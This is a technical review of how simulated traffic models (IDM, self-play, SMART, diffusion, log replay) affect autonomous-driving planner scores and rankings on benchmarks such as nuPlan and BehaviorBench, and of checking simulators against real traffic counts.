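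The rule-based planners reached their goals in at most 31% of the interactive scenes, so they may have avoided collisions by hardly moving and rarely entering a conflict. But Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a hybrid planner that combines PDM-Closed with the self-play policy. Among IDM cars, it reached its goal in 76.7% of scenes, nearly as often as the self-play planner, and caused a collision in 0.8%. The self-play planner could therefore probably have avoided most of its collisions with IDM cars without giving up much progress.

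Distelzweig and colleagues also measured collisions at intervals during training, which lasted 100 billion agent steps (an agent step is one vehicle acting once). When the policy drove among copies of itself, its collision rate was close to zero at every checkpoint. The rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars and did not improve steadily. The gap between the two rates was even larger for a second policy, which had a richer but fixed reward.

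These curves are stronger evidence than the score table because they compare the same policy in two kinds of traffic throughout its training. If the policy merely lacked practice at avoiding crashes, more training should have helped in both. But it was still hitting IDM cars when it had almost nothing left to learn from driving among copies of itself, so more of the same self-play seems unlikely to fix the problem.

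The policy's good performance depends on the traffic it trained with. The curves do not show it getting steadily worse among IDM cars, as the everyday sense of overfitting might suggest, and it may never have learned to handle them.

The benchmark has not tested the opposite case, since none of its planners learned to drive by trial and error among IDM cars. Such a planner could plausibly exploit the way IDM cars brake for anyone who cuts in, but these experiments neither confirm nor refute that.

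### Does reward conditioning solve the problem?

Supporters of self-play can reply that these policies lacked GIGAFLOW's main defence against overfitting, which is reward conditioning that produces both careful and reckless drivers in its traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues agree that such conditioning narrows the gap, but point to the enormous amount of training GIGAFLOW used. Their networks were also small, with about 0.6 million parameters to GIGAFLOW's roughly 6 million.

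*CounterPlay* provides a more direct test of reward conditioning. Before trying its own training method, the paper ran a reward-conditioned policy on BehaviorBench after 100 billion steps of self-play. Here are that policy's scores on the interactive set beside those of the plain self-play planner:

| Traffic | Plain self-play planner | Reward-conditioned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 59.5 | 66.8 |
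| Mixture of styles | 42.6 | 59.3 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 59.0 |
| Log replay | 37.1 | 55.7 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 49.0 |

The conditioned planner did better than the plain planner in all eight kinds of traffic. The difference was largest among aggressive drivers, where the conditioned planner scored 68.5 and the plain planner 46.5. It also scored about 19 points higher with log replay, where the plain planner had been weakest. Averaged over all eight kinds, the conditioned planner caused a collision in 3.8% of tests and the plain planner in 6.1%. Conditioning may not explain all of the improvement, because the conditioned policy also had a richer reward and controlled the car through smoother changes in acceleration.

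The gain was small with IDM cars. The conditioned planner scored 17% lower with them than in the mixture of styles, which is its own kind of traffic, whereas all four planners in the first table scored higher with IDM cars than in the mixture. The plain self-play planner, which scored 6% higher, is the fairest comparison because it also drives assertively and had trained in neither kind of traffic. The conditioned planner therefore seems to have an advantage in its own kind of traffic too. In Distelzweig and colleagues' own test, a conditioned planner set to the normal style caused collisions in 3.7% of scenes with IDM cars, barely below the plain planner's 4.0%.

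A further result, from *CounterPlay*, weakly supports the same conclusion. After a billion more steps of ordinary self-play, the conditioned policy's interactive scores rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the four kinds of conditioned traffic and fell by about 2.2 points with both SMART and log replay. Growing overfitting would produce this pattern, but the policy's score with IDM cars rose by 2 points, and on the random scenes it improved with SMART and log replay too.

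### What benchmarks with IDM traffic can show

Another reply is that conditioned policies can do well on outside benchmarks, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found with GIGAFLOW.

The GIGAFLOW planner was trained by self-play, without IDM cars. When it drove among them in Waymax, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 0.61% for the recorded human drives. This suggests that self-play does not always produce a planner that fails in traffic it did not train with.

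Conditioning alone does not guarantee such a result. Sisask and colleagues also used it, but the better of their two policies, which had far less training than GIGAFLOW, collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes. In 14% of the 56 failures they reviewed, the policy hit a car that braked in front of it or came from the side. In another 11%, it moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

However, a benchmark with IDM traffic tests only one alternative to self-play, and cars in both kinds of traffic brake for a vehicle that is already in front of them in their lane. A planner could learn to cut in and rely on the car behind to brake. This would work in both kinds of traffic, but a distracted human might not brake in time.

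The benchmark scenes can also be too easy to expose a weakness, since planners seldom have to negotiate with anyone in Val14. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a plain self-play policy on nuPlan's maps and tested it on Val14 with IDM traffic, where it scored 67.2 and PDM-Closed scored 92.1. The policy's higher collision rate explains part of the gap, but under nuPlan's weights its lower marks for comfort and time to collision could account for about 17 of the 25 points. On InterPlan, which has harder scenes, the policy scored 42.1 and PDM-Closed 41.7. A planner can therefore score low on Val14 because it drives uncomfortably, and a high score does not prove that a planner can deal with unfamiliar drivers.

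Some planners are trained with IDM traffic. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues included IDM cars in TerraZero's training traffic, so its score of 94.2 on Val14 is weak evidence of how well it would perform with a traffic model it hadn't trained with.

Researchers can also test a policy by having it drive among policies from other training runs. NOMAD passed this test, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* takes the result as evidence against overfitting to particular partners. But the runs shared a reward and a human anchor, so their policies resembled each other much more than a self-play policy resembles SMART or IDM. The test can therefore reveal conventions that arose by chance in one run, but not habits that the training method produces every time.

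### Possible remedies

Distelzweig and colleagues propose the hybrid planner. It first runs PDM-Closed, which assumes that everyone else will keep their current velocity. If any of PDM-Closed's 15 candidate trajectories is acceptable, the hybrid follows the best one. If every candidate would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid takes the self-play policy's eight most probable actions, simulates each for one second, and picks the one that scores best under BehaviorBench's own formula.

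| Traffic, interactive set | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 59.5 | 29.2 | 74.0 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 | 62.9 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 | 57.1 |
| Log replay | 37.1 | 20.7 | 52.4 |
| Mixture of styles | 42.6 | 12.7 | 44.9 |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 8.4 | 39.1 |

The hybrid scores higher than both of its parts in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, but its score depends on the traffic almost as much as the self-play planner's does. It falls by 23% from self-play traffic to IDM, compared with 24% for the self-play planner. The hybrid also still causes a collision in 11.5% of scenes with log replay. Some of its gain must come from choosing actions with the same formula used to score them, much as PDM-Closed benefits from its copy of nuPlan's metrics.

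In the interactive scenes, the score gradually fell when the researchers simulated the policy's actions for more than a second. They blame the assumption that other cars will not react, which makes almost any move into dense traffic look dangerous. On the nuPlan benchmarks, where simulation was too slow to compare several actions, the hybrid scored 92.5 on Val14 and 43.2 on InterPlan, only slightly above PDM-Closed.

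A simpler idea is to vary the opponents. *CounterPlay* tested this by letting earlier versions of the conditioned policy drive some of the cars during a billion steps of extra training. The average score on the interactive set rose from 58.5 to 58.7, exactly as it did with ordinary self-play, and the score with log replay fell. Earlier versions of a policy may be less skilled, but they learned from the same reward and the same kind of partner, so they probably add little variety.

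In the paper, adding a human anchor during the extra training raised the average score on random scenes to 69.9, compared with 68.2 for ordinary self-play. On interactive scenes, it did not change the average but lowered the score with IDM cars from 49.0 to 44.9. Human data might have a larger effect if it were used from the start, since the anchor was added only for the last 1% of training.

*CounterPlay*'s own method, which teaches the policy from successful retries of its failures, helped in all eight kinds of traffic. The paper reports that the gains over ordinary extra self-play were largest with log replay, IDM and SMART, and interprets this as a sign of better handling of unfamiliar drivers. But ordinary self-play had made the policy worse with two of those three. Compared with the policy before any extra training, the method gained an average of 8.4 points with the three unfamiliar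 traffic models and 8.2 points with the conditioned drivers, so it improved driving in both but did little to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic.

### Adding self-play to a mixture

If the problem is a lack of variety, self-play might work best when mixed with other kinds of traffic. *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a planner called DriveRL that trains in recorded nuPlan scenes, half with log replay and half with IDM traffic. Some cars ahead of it also brake without warning. In a variant, the policy also drives up to ten neighbouring vehicles, and IDM or log replay controls the rest.

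Xiaomi's researchers tested both versions on Val14 and two smaller sets of nuPlan scenes. Test14-hard contains scenes where PDM-Closed did badly, and Test14-random is a random selection.

| Test set | Traffic | Without self-play | With self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Log replay | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Val14 | IDM | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Test14-hard | Log replay | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 89.2 | 89.0 |
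| Test14-random | Log replay | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Test14-random | IDM | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 93.0 | 93.1 |

Self-play made no consistent difference. The version in the table was the best of four self-play variants. The other three, which added random disturbances or extra variety to training, averaged 92.2 to 92.4. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the self-play version had twice as many updates but a quarter as many simulated scenes running at once.

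The researchers attribute the small benefit to nuPlan's IDM traffic, which they say does not reward more natural interaction. That can explain only half the tests, since the other half used log replay. A broader explanation is that DriveRL had already trained with both kinds of traffic, so the tests would not have shown any benefit self-play gave it with other kinds of driver. Xiaomi evidently expects such a benefit, because it used self-play for the version it put in real cars.

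Training on the mixture seems useful. DriveRL's scores with log replay and IDM differ by less than a point on every set, whereas OpenGigaflow, which trained only by self-play, scored more than four points lower on Val14 with log replay than with IDM. This shows that a planner can learn to handle two traffic models at once, but DriveZero's experiment cannot show whether training with two also prepares it for a third.

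### A practical test for overfitting

A fair test has to separate three things: how good the planner is, how hard the traffic is, and how much the planner gains from familiar traffic. Two planners are enough for a first estimate if each trained in a different kind of traffic. Call them A and B, and test both in both kinds:

home advantage = [(A in A's traffic + B in B's traffic) − (A in B's traffic + B in A's traffic)] / 2

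If B's traffic lowers both planners' scores by ten points, both sums fall by ten and the difference between them stays the same. The difference also stays the same if planner A scores higher than planner B by the same amount in either traffic, because that advantage adds equally to both sums.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of overfitting. The plain self-play planner scored 59.5 in its own traffic and 42.6 in the mixture of styles, a loss of about 17 points. The reward-conditioned planner, treating the mixture as its own traffic, scored 59.3 there and 66.8 in the plain planner's traffic. On average, the planners scored [(59.5 + 59.3) − (42.6 + 66.8)] / 2, or about 4.7 points, higher in their own traffic. If both benefit equally from familiar traffic, about 5 of the 17 points the plain planner lost come from overfitting and 12 from harder traffic. The estimate is uncertain because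 the scores come from two papers, which may have used different copies of the conditioned drivers, and the plain planner's scores varied by a couple of points between training runs.

A proper test for overfitting would train the same network with the same reward separately in several kinds of traffic, then test each resulting planner in all of them and in a few kinds that none of the planners trained in. The map, starting positions and scoring rule should stay fixed. *World Models as Adversaries* follows part of this design on Test14-hard, where it changes only the model that drives the other cars. A scene that a planner fails to complete counts as zero instead of being left out, so failures can't raise the average.

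Collisions need a separate count because the total score can hide them, and testing good planners takes many scenes because they rarely collide. Suppose a planner collides in 0.1% of scenes in familiar traffic and 0.2% in unfamiliar traffic. In 10,000 scenes of each, it would have about 10 collisions in familiar traffic and 20 in unfamiliar traffic, a difference that could still be due to chance. Simulation speed matters because so many scenes are needed. With an IDM planner on a single processor core, BehaviorBench took 1.84 seconds per scene and nuPlan took 27.25. At those speeds, 10,000 scenes in each of five kinds of traffic would take about 26 hours in BehaviorBench and 16 days in nuPlan.

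The same test should be possible on roads converted from OpenStreetMap, although nobody has reported running it there. Log replay is unavailable without recordings, but a developer could hold out IDM cars with unusual settings, a SMART model trained in another city, and self-play drivers with a different reward. At least one of the held-out models should include drivers who sometimes fail to brake, because a planner that depends on others giving way could pass the tests against all the other models.

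## Whether more realistic traffic changes which planner scores best

Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare planners. Simple traffic would distort that comparison if it raised some planners' scores more than others'. Two studies from late 2025 tested this by replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by models trained on recorded driving. Both kept nuPlan's surveyed maps, recorded starting positions and scoring rule, but their results partly contradict each other.

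### Thirteen planners among SMART cars

Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, a model that predicts each car's next half-second of movement, to drive the other vehicles. They trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes and tested the planners on 1,090 scenes from Val14, the 280 scenes of Test14-hard, and 30 InterPlan scenes that require a lane change. One of the 14 planners they count is the recorded human path, which stays the same whatever the other cars do.

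Each cell below gives the score with IDM traffic, then with SMART traffic. The last column averages the separate results for light, medium and dense traffic.

| Planner | Method | Val14 | Test14-hard | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 | 56 → 49 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 | 62 → 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation | 93 → 89 | 76 → 72 | 62 → 54 |
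| Pluto | Rules and imitation | 87 → 84 | 76 → 69 | 52 → 49 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 | 26 → 29 |
| GameFormer | Rules and imitation | 82 → 78 | 70 → 62 | 30 → 38 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 | 63 → 57 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 → 72 | 59 → 58 | 55 → 38 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 70 → 65 | 58 → 51 | 58 → 23 |
| DTPP | Rules and imitation | 64 → 62 | 47 → 47 | 68 → 46 |
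| GC-PGP | Imitation | 56 → 50 | 43 → 41 | 35 → 15 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 55 → 53 | 37 → 38 | 23 → 16 |
| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 51 → 43 | 41 → 38 | 10 → 5 |
| Recorded human path | – | 80 → 76 | 69 → 64 | – |

Nearly all the scores fell under SMART traffic, by about four points on average on both Val14 and Test14-hard. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic inflates planners' scores and distorts their ranking. The results clearly support the first claim, but the ranking hardly changed on these two larger sets. Of the 78 possible pairs of the 13 planners, SMART traffic reversed the order of only one on Val14, the weak planners GC-PGP and PDM-Open. On Test14-hard it reversed two, with Diffusion Planner overtaking GameFormer and PlanTF overtaking the IDM planner.

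In the lane-change scenes it reversed 15. DTPP, which searches a tree of possible trajectories, dropped from first to sixth, and PlanCNN from fifth to tenth. IDM traffic therefore distorted the ranking only slightly in routine driving, but much more where planners had to deal with cars in the next lane.

Hagedorn and colleagues also found that imitation planners lost an average of 5.2 points on Val14, while rule-based planners lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, imitation planners lost 2.8 and rule-based planners 4.5, which the researchers take as a sign that fixed rules work less well in difficult interactions. But only two of the planners are purely rule-based, and on Test14-hard the IDM planner lost seven points while PDM-Closed lost two, fewer than Diffusion Planner's five.

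### Why some scores fell and others rose

On Val14, learned planners' scores fell most for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, and changed little for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit. This fits the researchers' explanation that IDM cars make driving among them easier by leaving large gaps and yielding early.

In lane changes, turns from a standstill and some other busy scenes, scores fell less or rose. SMART cars, unlike IDM cars, can react to a vehicle moving over from the next lane. This matters most for the IDM planner, which does not react to such vehicles either, and switching to SMART traffic raised its score by up to 12% in these scenes. Scores in IDM traffic therefore understate how well many planners handle interactions. IDM traffic is too easy in some scenes and too awkward in others, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every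 score would not correct for it.

As evidence that SMART is more realistic, Hagedorn and colleagues report that its cars deviate from their recorded positions by an average of 0.75 m over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. They also cite WOSAC realism scores of 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for IDM, but these come from earlier tests on Waymo scenes, so they don't measure the version of SMART used in nuPlan.

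That version also left out unusual driving because it always took its most probable action. CaRL's one-point lead over PDM-Closed on Val14 might disappear in repeated runs with more varied drivers. The released software can produce such runs, but the researchers left them for later work.

### Dense traffic and sudden failures

The largest drops came in the ten lane-change scenes with dense traffic:

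| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 46 |
| PlanTF | 74 | 42 |
| CaRL | 66 | 29 |
| Diffusion Planner | 16 | 27 |
| DTPP | 73 | 24 |
| PlanCNN | 61 | 0 |
| GC-PGP | 61 | 0 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly when a scene differs too much from their training data, while rule-based planners get worse gradually. The drops to zero support this, although Diffusion Planner improved from a very low score. With only ten scenes, a single failure can lower the average by up to ten points. SMART may also have handled these scenes poorly, because InterPlan's designers added cars to the recorded scenes by hand.

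The rule-based planners' results are steady partly because of how they are scored. PDM-Closed scores about 62 in these scenes with IDM traffic without ever reaching the required lane. With SMART traffic, the IDM planner, which only controls its distance to the car ahead, ranked first in the lane-change test overall. More realistic traffic cannot make a ranking meaningful if planners score higher by not attempting the task.

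CaRL learned by trial and error among IDM cars, and BehaviorBench included no planner trained this way. CaRL lost only three points on each of the larger sets but 37 in dense lane changes. Hagedorn and colleagues see this as sensitivity to the training traffic. But PlanTF and DTPP, which learned from recordings, also lost 32 and 49 points, so CaRL's drop is not clear evidence of overfitting to IDM.

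The researchers also report that planners trained in closed loop were the best and the steadiest. CaRL scores highest on both larger sets and leads PDM-Closed by eight points on Test14-hard with SMART traffic. The claim about steadiness is weaker, because CaRL lost three points on each set, while PDM-Closed, which had no training, lost four and two. CaRL was also the only reinforcement learner tested, so its results may owe as much to its reward or amount of training as to closed-loop training in general.

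### A reversal with diffusion traffic

*nuPlan-R* replaces the IDM cars with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible movements step by step. To save computing time, the model controls only the cars most likely to affect the ego vehicle, based on their distance, relative speed and heading. The others replay their recorded movements.

The study tested eight planners. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 with IDM traffic to 67.3 with diffusion traffic, while Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7 and PlanTF from 60.3 to 73.4, so both overtook it. In all, six of the 28 pairs of planners changed order. On Test14-random, which contains more ordinary scenes, no pair changed order, but PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2.

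With diffusion traffic on Test14-hard, PDM-Closed lost to PlanTF because it had more mediocre scores, not more outright failures. It avoided a score of zero in 81% of scenes, compared with 79% for PlanTF, but it scored above half on every core measure in only 47% of scenes, compared with 67% for PlanTF. The study does not report these two measures for IDM traffic, so they cannot show how much the traffic contributed to the result.

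### What the human path reveals

On Test14-random, the recorded human path scored 75.9 with IDM traffic and 94.3 with diffusion traffic. The path was the same in both runs, so the other cars caused the whole 18-point difference. As on Val14, the path cannot adapt when IDM cars get in its way. A planner that imitates human drivers may lose points for the same reason, which could explain why PlanTF and Diffusion Planner gained so much when diffusion traffic replaced IDM traffic.

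However, the human path would also score well if the new cars repeated the recording. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced Diffusion Planner, reports log-replay scores on the same test sets. On Test14-random, the scores for the human path and five of the planners differ by less than one point from those in diffusion traffic. (UrbanDriver's scores differ more, but the two papers seem to have used different versions of it.) On Test14-hard with log replay, PDM-Closed scored 65.1 and Diffusion Planner 76.0, so the reversal appears even without learned traffic.

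The design of *nuPlan-R* may keep its traffic close to the recording. Many cars replay the log, and the diffusion model receives a goal for each car it controls. If the goals come from the recording, they would steer each car towards where it really went. The ego vehicle's collision rate was 1.45% with diffusion traffic, 1.53% with log replay and 2.33% with IDM.

Similar scores do not prove that the diffusion cars ignore the ego vehicle, because nuPlan does not penalise a planner when another car hits it from behind. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *AETHER* that excluding such collisions can hide a large difference in how traffic reacts. They tested four camera-based planners in scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. The other cars either replayed the log or followed their recorded routes and braked when something blocked them. Over 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic cut collisions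 that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance. The four planners ranked in the same order both times, although adjacent planners scored too closely to be told apart. Counting rear-end collisions in the same way would show how much the cars in nuPlan-R react.

### Two realistic simulators, two winners

The next table puts the results for Test14-hard side by side. The log-replay scores come from the Diffusion Planner paper.

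| Planner | IDM | SMART | Diffusion traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 74 | 67 | 65 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 67 | 66 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 63 | 76 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 86 | 86 |

In both studies, the rule-based planners do worse on hard scenes when other traffic replaces IDM. The results for imitation planners differ between the studies. PDM-Closed leads Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but trails it by 8 in diffusion traffic. The studies' IDM scores for these planners are within about a point of each other, so the difference comes from the traffic that replaced IDM.

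The human path's scores suggest that each simulator may err in a different direction. The path scored 86 in log replay but 64 with SMART, even lower than with IDM, which is surprising if SMART cars stay so close to the recording. However, the 0.75 m figure covers only eight seconds, and a nuPlan scene lasts 15, so errors may build up later. A recorded path also cannot adapt when a SMART driver makes a different but reasonable choice, so realistic traffic should lower its score somewhat, but a drop of 22 points seems large. With diffusion traffic the score did not drop at all, which suggests that those cars hardly depart from the recording.

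*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the shifts in both studies. Some scores compare a planner with the recorded driver, so they penalise good driving that differs from the recording. In 150 Waymo scenes, the paper's planner had scores that differed from the human path's by an average of 0.04 percentage points on 16 measures of safety and rule-following, but it did 10.1 points worse on two measures that compare it with the recording.

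They did not test nuPlan's score, which has no term for following the human driver's path but does measure progress against the human's. nuPlan's scoring rule stayed the same while the traffic changed, so the rule alone cannot have caused the shifts. It could have magnified them if the new cars slowed some planners down. Publishing each planner's progress scores separately would show how much this mattered.

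### Planners and traffic from the same recordings

A planner may score better in traffic simulated by a model that learned from the same recordings. If both have copied the same drivers, the planner will merge when the traffic model predicts it will, and a high benchmark score could reflect the shared training data rather than skill.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal that might have this cause. Its planner, BIBeR, and the rule-based SPDM choose among similar candidate trajectories. SPDM assumes other cars will keep their current velocity, while BIBeR starts from a learned forecast of their movements and computes how they would respond to each candidate. In InterPlan's 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM led 84.1 to 81.2 with IDM traffic, but BIBeR led 70.0 to 63.4 with SMART traffic. The clearest difference was in time to collision, which BIBeR kept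 above the limit in 26 scenes and SPDM in 20.

The researchers argue that a forecasting model trained on human driving predicts IDM cars poorly because they do not drive like people. That is plausible, but the forecasting model and SMART both learned from nuPlan recordings, so BIBeR may simply be good at predicting SMART. On Val14, SPDM stayed ahead in both kinds of traffic.

Other results count against a large effect. In Hagedorn and colleagues' study, the imitation planners lost more on Val14 than the rule-based ones when SMART controlled the traffic, although shared recordings should have helped them. In BehaviorBench, by Distelzweig and colleagues, a planner that itself used SMART gained only about two points more than PDM-Closed when SMART replaced IDM as the traffic model. Zhang and colleagues found that learned traffic reacts worse once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, so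 an imitation planner that stays near that path could benefit even if it was trained on other data.

To rule out the effect, researchers could train an imitation planner and a traffic model on nuPlan, train a second copy of each on Waymo, and test every pairing of planner and traffic model on the same scenes. The home-advantage formula given earlier would then measure the average benefit of training both on the same recordings. A benefit of two or three points would be far too small to explain the 15-point swing between PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner in diffusion traffic.

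Splitting nuPlan's scenes at random would not be enough, because both halves would come from the same cities and the same company's drivers. Hagedorn and colleagues trained versions of SMART on Waymo data while choosing a model, but they ran the planners only with a version trained on nuPlan.

### Rankings on roads without recordings

Simulators built from public maps often depend on rule-based traffic. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists SUMO as running on OpenStreetMap networks with car-following formulas such as IDM. Nobody has repeated these ranking experiments on such a network, so any conclusion about map-only simulators is an inference.

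A simulator with IDM traffic is probably good enough to separate strong planners from weak ones in routine driving. Its scores should not be used to choose between two planners a few points apart, or to predict which will merge better. nuPlan's IDM cars lack rules for changing lanes and for reacting to cars in the next lane. A simulator's builder could add such rules, so the studies do not show that every rule-based model would distort a ranking as much as nuPlan's IDM does.

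The number of cars matters as well. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with a few IDM cars, about half of the runs switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5–6% when they repeated the original test. One planner's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The swap changed both the number of cars and how they drove, so IDM alone may not explain the differences. A map-only simulator has to estimate both, and traffic that is too sparse could make a poor planner look safe.

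A road without recordings also has no human path to check the simulation against. In nuPlan, the drop in the human path's score from 94 to 76 shows that something is wrong with the IDM traffic. Developers could miss the same fault in a converted town, and they would need another standard for progress, such as the time the route takes at the speed limit.

A partial substitute is to include planners with known faults. *SPACeR* tested traffic with 38 planners, including one with its collision check switched off and several whose training rewards ignored or encouraged collisions. If a simulator ranks such a planner above an otherwise identical one that tries to avoid crashes, the simulator's traffic or scoring is at fault. Developers could run this check on any map and compare their real candidates in several kinds of traffic. If the winner changes with the traffic, they cannot yet rely on the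 simulator to choose between them.

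## Whether simulation results predict driving on real roads

Most of the results so far come from comparing planners inside simulators. To learn whether these results hold on real roads, researchers have to compare the simulator with real-world measurements. They can compare how many cars use each street, what a driving model plans when given real and simulated images of the same scene, or how the same planner drives in both settings. The last comparison is the most informative, but few groups have published one.

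### Traffic counts and travel times

Traffic engineers usually check a simulated town by comparing its traffic flows (vehicles passing a point in a given time) with roadside counts. Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo (2021) did this in *Getting Real* for a SUMO model of Barcelona. The roads came from OpenStreetMap. The core area has 2,506 km of them, and about 2.06 million car trips cross it in a simulated day. Mobile phone records showed where trips began and ended, and travel surveys set their total number and timing.

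Wrong lane counts, speed limits and junction layouts in the map held up the simulated traffic, so Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo first had to find the worst errors with short trial runs and correct them from satellite and street-level images. The city's real signal timings were unavailable, so the simulated lights responded to the traffic in front of them.

The average simulated trip took about 1,400 seconds, compared with 1,410 seconds in the surveys. Simulated traffic flows also correlated with real flows across the city's counting stations, with a linear fit that had a slope of 0.91 and explained 81% of the variation.

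A stricter test looks at each road separately, using the GEH statistic:

GEH = √[(S − O)² / ((S + O) / 2)]

S is the simulated flow and O is the observed flow, usually in vehicles per hour. If the simulator sends 600 vehicles an hour down a street where a counter recorded 500, the difference is 100 and the average is 550. GEH is then √(10,000 / 550), or 4.3. Engineers treat values below 5 as a good match and values above 10 as a bad one, and they want at least 85% of roads to be below 5.

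The same percentage error gives a lower GEH on a quiet road than on a busy one. A simulated flow of 6,000 vehicles an hour on a motorway that carries 5,000 is 20% too high and has a GEH of 13.5.

In Barcelona, only 38% of the roads had a GEH below 5. The test may have been stricter than it appears, because the city publishes daily averages and the usual GEH limits are meant for hourly flows. If 10,000 vehicles are counted in a day and 12,000 are simulated, the 20% error gives a GEH of 19.1. If the study used daily totals, as its data suggest, a road with 10,000 vehicles a day had to be within about 5% to pass, whereas an hourly flow of 500 would pass with an error of more than 20%.

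Even so, the simulation had large errors on individual streets that the good average travel time did not show. Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo suggests that the simulated drivers used side streets too much and so bypassed the counters on main roads. The counts were also not a fully independent check, because they were used to help choose two settings for how drivers pick routes. But adjusting two settings for a whole city can do little to make the simulation match hundreds of counters.

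A model can match counts much more closely if its builders fit the traffic to them. *MobiCugat* (Bazán-Guillén, Rubio-Jornet and colleagues, 2026) models Sant Cugat del Vallès, a town near Barcelona where 102 cameras read number plates to enforce a low-emission zone. It uses reinforcement learning to generate trips that reproduce the camera counts, with an average error of 2.3% to 2.9%, depending on the time of day. Because the model was fitted to and tested against counts from the same cameras, this error does not show how well it predicts traffic on streets without cameras.

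### What a matching count leaves out

Bazán-Guillén and colleagues point out that many patterns of trips can produce the same traffic counts. Suppose 100 cars an hour enter a junction from the west and 100 from the south, while 100 leave to the east and 100 to the north. Every car might drive straight on, so the two streams cross, or every car from the west might turn left and every car from the south turn right, so the streams never meet. The counts are the same in both cases, but getting through the junction is much harder for a planner in the first.

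Number plates can narrow the possibilities because they show where the same car appeared next. Researchers analysed about 470,000 vehicle records from Sant Cugat and found that pure through traffic made up only 3.8% of movements, which substantially revised earlier survey estimates.

Even if simulated cars follow the correct routes, they may not yield as real drivers do. Suppose 300 cars an hour join a main road from a side street. As long as the queue clears, a counter downstream registers the same 300 cars whether their drivers wait for six-second gaps or force their way into two-second gaps and make the cars behind brake hard. The average travel time across the city would hardly change either. But a planner learning to merge would learn to wait for a long gap from the first kind of traffic and to force its way into a short one from the second.

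To keep traffic moving, SUMO can also "teleport" a car to the next stretch of its route when the car has collided or been stuck for too long. This happened to around 5% of the traffic in the better Barcelona runs. City-wide flow can stay realistic despite these jumps, but if a planner were driving the car behind, the stuck car would vanish from the road ahead.

Flow checks therefore help researchers decide whether a converted town has roughly the right number of cars in the right places. To check how those cars behave, researchers need recordings of individual vehicles. The WOSAC realism score uses such recordings to evaluate movements, and NOMAD's classifier used them to evaluate starting scenes, but neither tests a planner on a real road.

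### The same scene in real and simulated images

Researchers can test a planner more directly by showing a driving model a real scene and a simulated copy of it, then comparing the plans. Dong, Shen and colleagues did this in *Ego2Flow* (November 2026), using six CARLA maps of real neighbourhoods. The driving dataset Argoverse 2 supplied detailed lanes, photographs and laser scans for the streets its cars had recorded. OpenStreetMap supplied the surrounding roads and building outlines, so that simulated traffic could enter, leave and queue beyond the recorded area.

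Where the two sources leave gaps, a generative model draws connecting lanes while the recorded lanes stay fixed. The software then matches position, direction, width and height at each joint. An AI agent decides which details matter for driving. For example, it may give a building a plainer surface, but it keeps the shape if the building hides approaching traffic. Automatic reviewers compare the finished map with the photographs and run test drives on it, and the agent repairs the faults they find.

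To test the maps, the researchers used OneVL, a driving model that plans from camera images, with its parameters fixed. It planned five seconds ahead from the recorded images of a moment, and again from rendered images of the same moment with the camera and the other cars in the same places. The table gives the distance in metres between the two plans for Ego2Flow and for Cam2Sim, the method with the next-lowest average error.

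| City | Ego2Flow, average | Cam2Sim, average | Ego2Flow, after 5 s | Cam2Sim, after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | 0.61 | 0.86 | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| Detroit | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Miami | 1.06 | 1.90 | 2.58 | 4.07 |
| Austin | 0.81 | 0.62 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Pittsburgh | 1.05 | 0.58 | 2.96 | 1.50 |
| Washington, D.C. | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.88 | 2.14 | 1.99 |

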